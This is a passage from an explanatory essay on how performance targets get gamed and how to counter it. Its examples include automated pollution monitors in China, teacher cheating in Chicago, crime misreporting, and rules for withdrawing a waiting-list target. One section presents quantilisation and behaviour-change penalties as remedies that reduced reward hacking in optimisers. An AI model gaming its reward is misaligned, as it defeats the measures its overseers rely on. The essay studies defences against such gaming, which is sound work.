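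Local officials in China used to collect and report air pollution data, and the central government judged them partly on the results. From 2012 the government tried to take people out of the reporting by introducing monitors that sent readings automatically. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used the different dates on which cities switched. In 654 separate comparisons, they checked for a sudden jump in readings on the day of the switch.

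Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35 percent immediately after the switch and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no matching jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Under-reporting had been worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

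Both studies show that independent measurement can greatly reduce relabelling. Independent measurement doesn't fix a bad proxy, because an accurate count of rats' tails would still have included the farmed ones. It also gives responders a new reason to influence conditions at the place or time of measurement. An official who can no longer change a reading could still spray water on the streets around the monitor.

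### Human judgement

A person who looks at the whole case can notice things that no formula includes. Manheim gives the example of programmers who review each other's work and mark down code written quickly but badly. But reviews take time, and colleagues may reward flattery or use their ratings to settle scores.

People with better information don't necessarily correct a faulty measure. In the American health programme, doctors received the software's scores and details from patients' records before considering whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each score band would have produced 26.9 percent. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, but Obermeyer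 and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

Officials can also keep the measure but stop attaching rewards or penalties to it. A hospital with unusual figures would then get a visit instead of a penalty, and the best performers could advise the weakest. This removes much of the reason to game the figures, but also much of the pressure to improve them. Keeping to this arrangement is harder than setting it up. Manheim describes how England's phonics check for six-year-olds was proposed as a way to find children at risk of reading problems but quickly became a way to hold schools to account.

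### Choosing at random among good options

Researchers who work on optimisers have proposed two further remedies. Both allow for the possibility that the highest-scoring option scores so well because it is harmful in a way nobody foresaw.

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a method called *quantilisation*. A program starts with a set of ordinary options, such as things people already do, keeps the highest-scoring fraction and picks one of those at random. Suppose a health ministry has 1,000 plans for shortening waiting lists, drawn from what hospitals have done before, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top-scoring plan removes patients from the lists without checking whether they still need care, and the other 999 are harmless.

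| How the ministry chooses | Average score | Chance of the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| At random from the top half | 75 | 0.2% |
| At random from the top tenth | 95 | 1% |
| At random from the top hundredth | 99.5 | 10% |
| The highest score | 100 | 100% |

Moving from the top tenth to the single best plan gains 5 points but raises the chance of harm from 1 percent to 100 percent. In general, choosing at random from the top tenth leads to at most ten times the expected harm of choosing at random from all the options. This limit holds even if the ministry doesn't know which plan is harmful.

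The limit protects less when more of the starting plans are harmful. If 50 of the 1,000 plans were harmful and all scored in the top tenth, half the draws would be harmful. The risk also grows with the number of decisions. If 100 hospitals each drew separately from the top tenth in the table, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would get the single harmful plan.

A government can make some of its own decisions at random, though it can't make managers choose their methods that way. It could pick a hospital at random from the best tenth for others to copy, or award a prize by lottery among all hospitals above a certain standard. Coming first would then bring no extra reward, so managers would have less reason to use extreme methods, but they could still cheat to qualify.

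### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

The second remedy is to subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from known behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues found that such penalties reduced reward hacking in their simulators. In the earlier school example, the school's value to pupils is x + y, the ministry rewards only x, and x² + y² = 2. The school starts at x = 0.5, with a value of 1.82. Suppose it now maximises x − k(x − 0.5)², where k is the weight of the penalty.

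| Weight of the penalty, k | Where the school stops, x | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.95 |

With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is too weak to keep the school from going to its limit. Any weight above about 0.61 leaves pupils better off than at the start, and a weight of 1 happens to give the best result. The ministry can't calculate these weights without knowing y, and Marklund and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that a helpful setting exists. When the possible harm is large, it makes sense to start with a heavy penalty and relax it gradually.

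The NHS could apply the idea by delaying the £33 payment whenever a hospital's removals move far from their past pattern, until outside clinicians have checked a sample. This would catch a sudden switch to a harmful method but miss harmful removals that were already routine. It would also delay payment to hospitals that had found a better way to treat people. Hospitals could change their behaviour in small steps, so officials should keep comparing removals with the original pattern, not just last year's.

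### Signs of gaming in the figures

Redesigning a target never closes every loophole, so someone also has to watch how responders meet it. Supervisors who see only the score may encourage gaming without knowing it. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes a company where workers with low scores on a measure called TechMetric risked remedial training. Managers praised rising scores and told low scorers to seek advice from colleagues who were gaming the measure heavily.

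Results that cluster just inside a threshold are one warning sign of false reporting. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system reported many readings just below the pollution limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Some clustering is innocent. For example, an ambulance crew may hurry to arrive within eight minutes. To distinguish false reports from real results, an investigator needs another measurement of the same events, such as the repeat readings in Gujarat or data from an ambulance's satellite tracker. The absence of a cluster does not rule out false reporting, because a careful cheat would spread the false results out.

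Falsified records can also contain patterns that honest ones seldom do. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago's elementary schools, where test scores had begun to affect which pupils moved up a grade and which schools went on probation. They combined two signs:

- A class's scores jumped one year and its pupils then fell back, as we would expect if they had never learned the material.
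- The answer sheets had unlikely patterns. Many pupils might give the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, or get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Either sign can occur by chance, so the evidence comes from how often they occur together. Suppose one list has the 50 classes out of 1,000 with the largest score jumps, and another has the 50 with the strangest answers. If the two signs were unrelated, only two or three classes would be on both lists. If 15 are, about a dozen need another explanation.

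Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they did so. In 2002 the school system let them test their method of detecting cheating by giving new exams to more than 100 classes under controlled conditions (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2003). Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept those gains, so the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching. The method would not detect a teacher who dropped science to practise for the test, because the pupils' answers would be their own.

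A measure that nobody rewards can help with that problem. The earlier surveys of English emergency patients showed less than half the improvement that hospitals reported. Officials should choose the comparison measure and collect a baseline before the target begins. They also have to avoid rewarding it later, because that would give responders a reason to manipulate it too.

### Misreporting in either direction

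Misreported figures can make a problem look worse as well as better, although investigators usually look for figures that are too good. *Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026) shows this possibility with a model of crime reporting. In the model, an offender may commit a crime, and an enforcer, such as a police force, decides how much effort to make and what to report. The enforcer may misreport because it cares about what the report signals to others. Whether the published figures overstate or understate crime depends on the conditions.

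A police chief whom the mayor judges on safety has a reason to record fewer crimes, while one who wants a larger budget or credit for uncovering crime has a reason to record more. An analyst therefore has to ask what readers will infer from the figure before deciding whether to look for undercounting or overcounting.

Gibilisco and Horz also find that making manipulation harder or riskier can increase misreporting. One possible reason is that people trust the figures more when they think lying is difficult, which makes a successful lie more valuable. This finding is compatible with the result in Gujarat, where stricter checks came with new pay and a new way of choosing auditors. It is still a reason to test a penalty for false reporting before relying on one.

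A policy's recorded effect can be very different from its true effect when reporting changes along with behaviour. Suppose crimes fall from 1,000 to 900. If police record 80 percent of them beforehand and 95 percent afterwards, the official count rises from 800 to 855. If they record only 60 percent afterwards, the count drops to 540, and a 10 percent fall in crime looks like a fall of about a third.

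Victims also affect the crime count by choosing whether to report. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* studied Secure Communities, an American programme that involved police in detecting unauthorised immigrants. Hispanic victims became less likely to report crimes, and offences against Hispanic people increased. These changes cancelled out, so the number of reported crimes stayed the same. A monitoring system that tracked only recorded crime would have missed the harm.

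### When to withdraw a target

Officials should agree on how much harm is too much before a target starts, because agreeing will be harder once they have defended the target in public and have results to protect. The invented waiting-list example from an earlier section shows what such a limit might look like. In that example, hospitals closed 400 duplicate cases, and the target did more harm than good once they had wrongly removed more than 115 patients. At 115, wrongful removals would make up 22 percent of the 515 closed cases.

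Suppose independent clinicians check 100 closed cases chosen at random. Because a sample this small is imprecise, the region needs a range instead of a single cut-off. It could adopt these rules:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| 14 or fewer wrongful removals in the sample | Keep the target, since the true share is very probably below 22 percent |
| 15 to 30 | Suspend payments and check a larger sample |
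| 31 or more | Withdraw the target, since the true share is very probably above 22 percent |
| Officially reported improvement is more than twice what patients report in surveys | Audit the records before publishing another result |
| Waits fall no faster than in similar regions without the target after two years | Withdraw the target even if nobody has found any harm |
| Evidence that the target has led to a death or permanent injury | Investigate at once and change the rule responsible |

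The survey rule would have led to an audit of England's emergency departments in the 2000s. In the middle band of the first three rules, the people who want to keep paying bear the burden of proof. A region more worried about losing faster treatment could keep paying during the second check.

These conditions are themselves proxy targets. A minister who wants to keep the policy has a reason to prefer lenient clinicians, and a hospital that dislikes it has a reason to make the results look bad. Neither should choose the sample or the people who check it. The target should also have an expiry date, so keeping it requires a decision.

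The plan also has to cover the withdrawal of the reward. If officials announce the last day of a payment months ahead, responders may rush to collect it, so the checks should continue until the final claim. Some harm will outlast the reward. Hanoi's rat farmers still had live rats when the bounty ended, and a hospital that stops earning £33 per closed case won't automatically look for the patients it removed by mistake. The original budget should include money for finding them.
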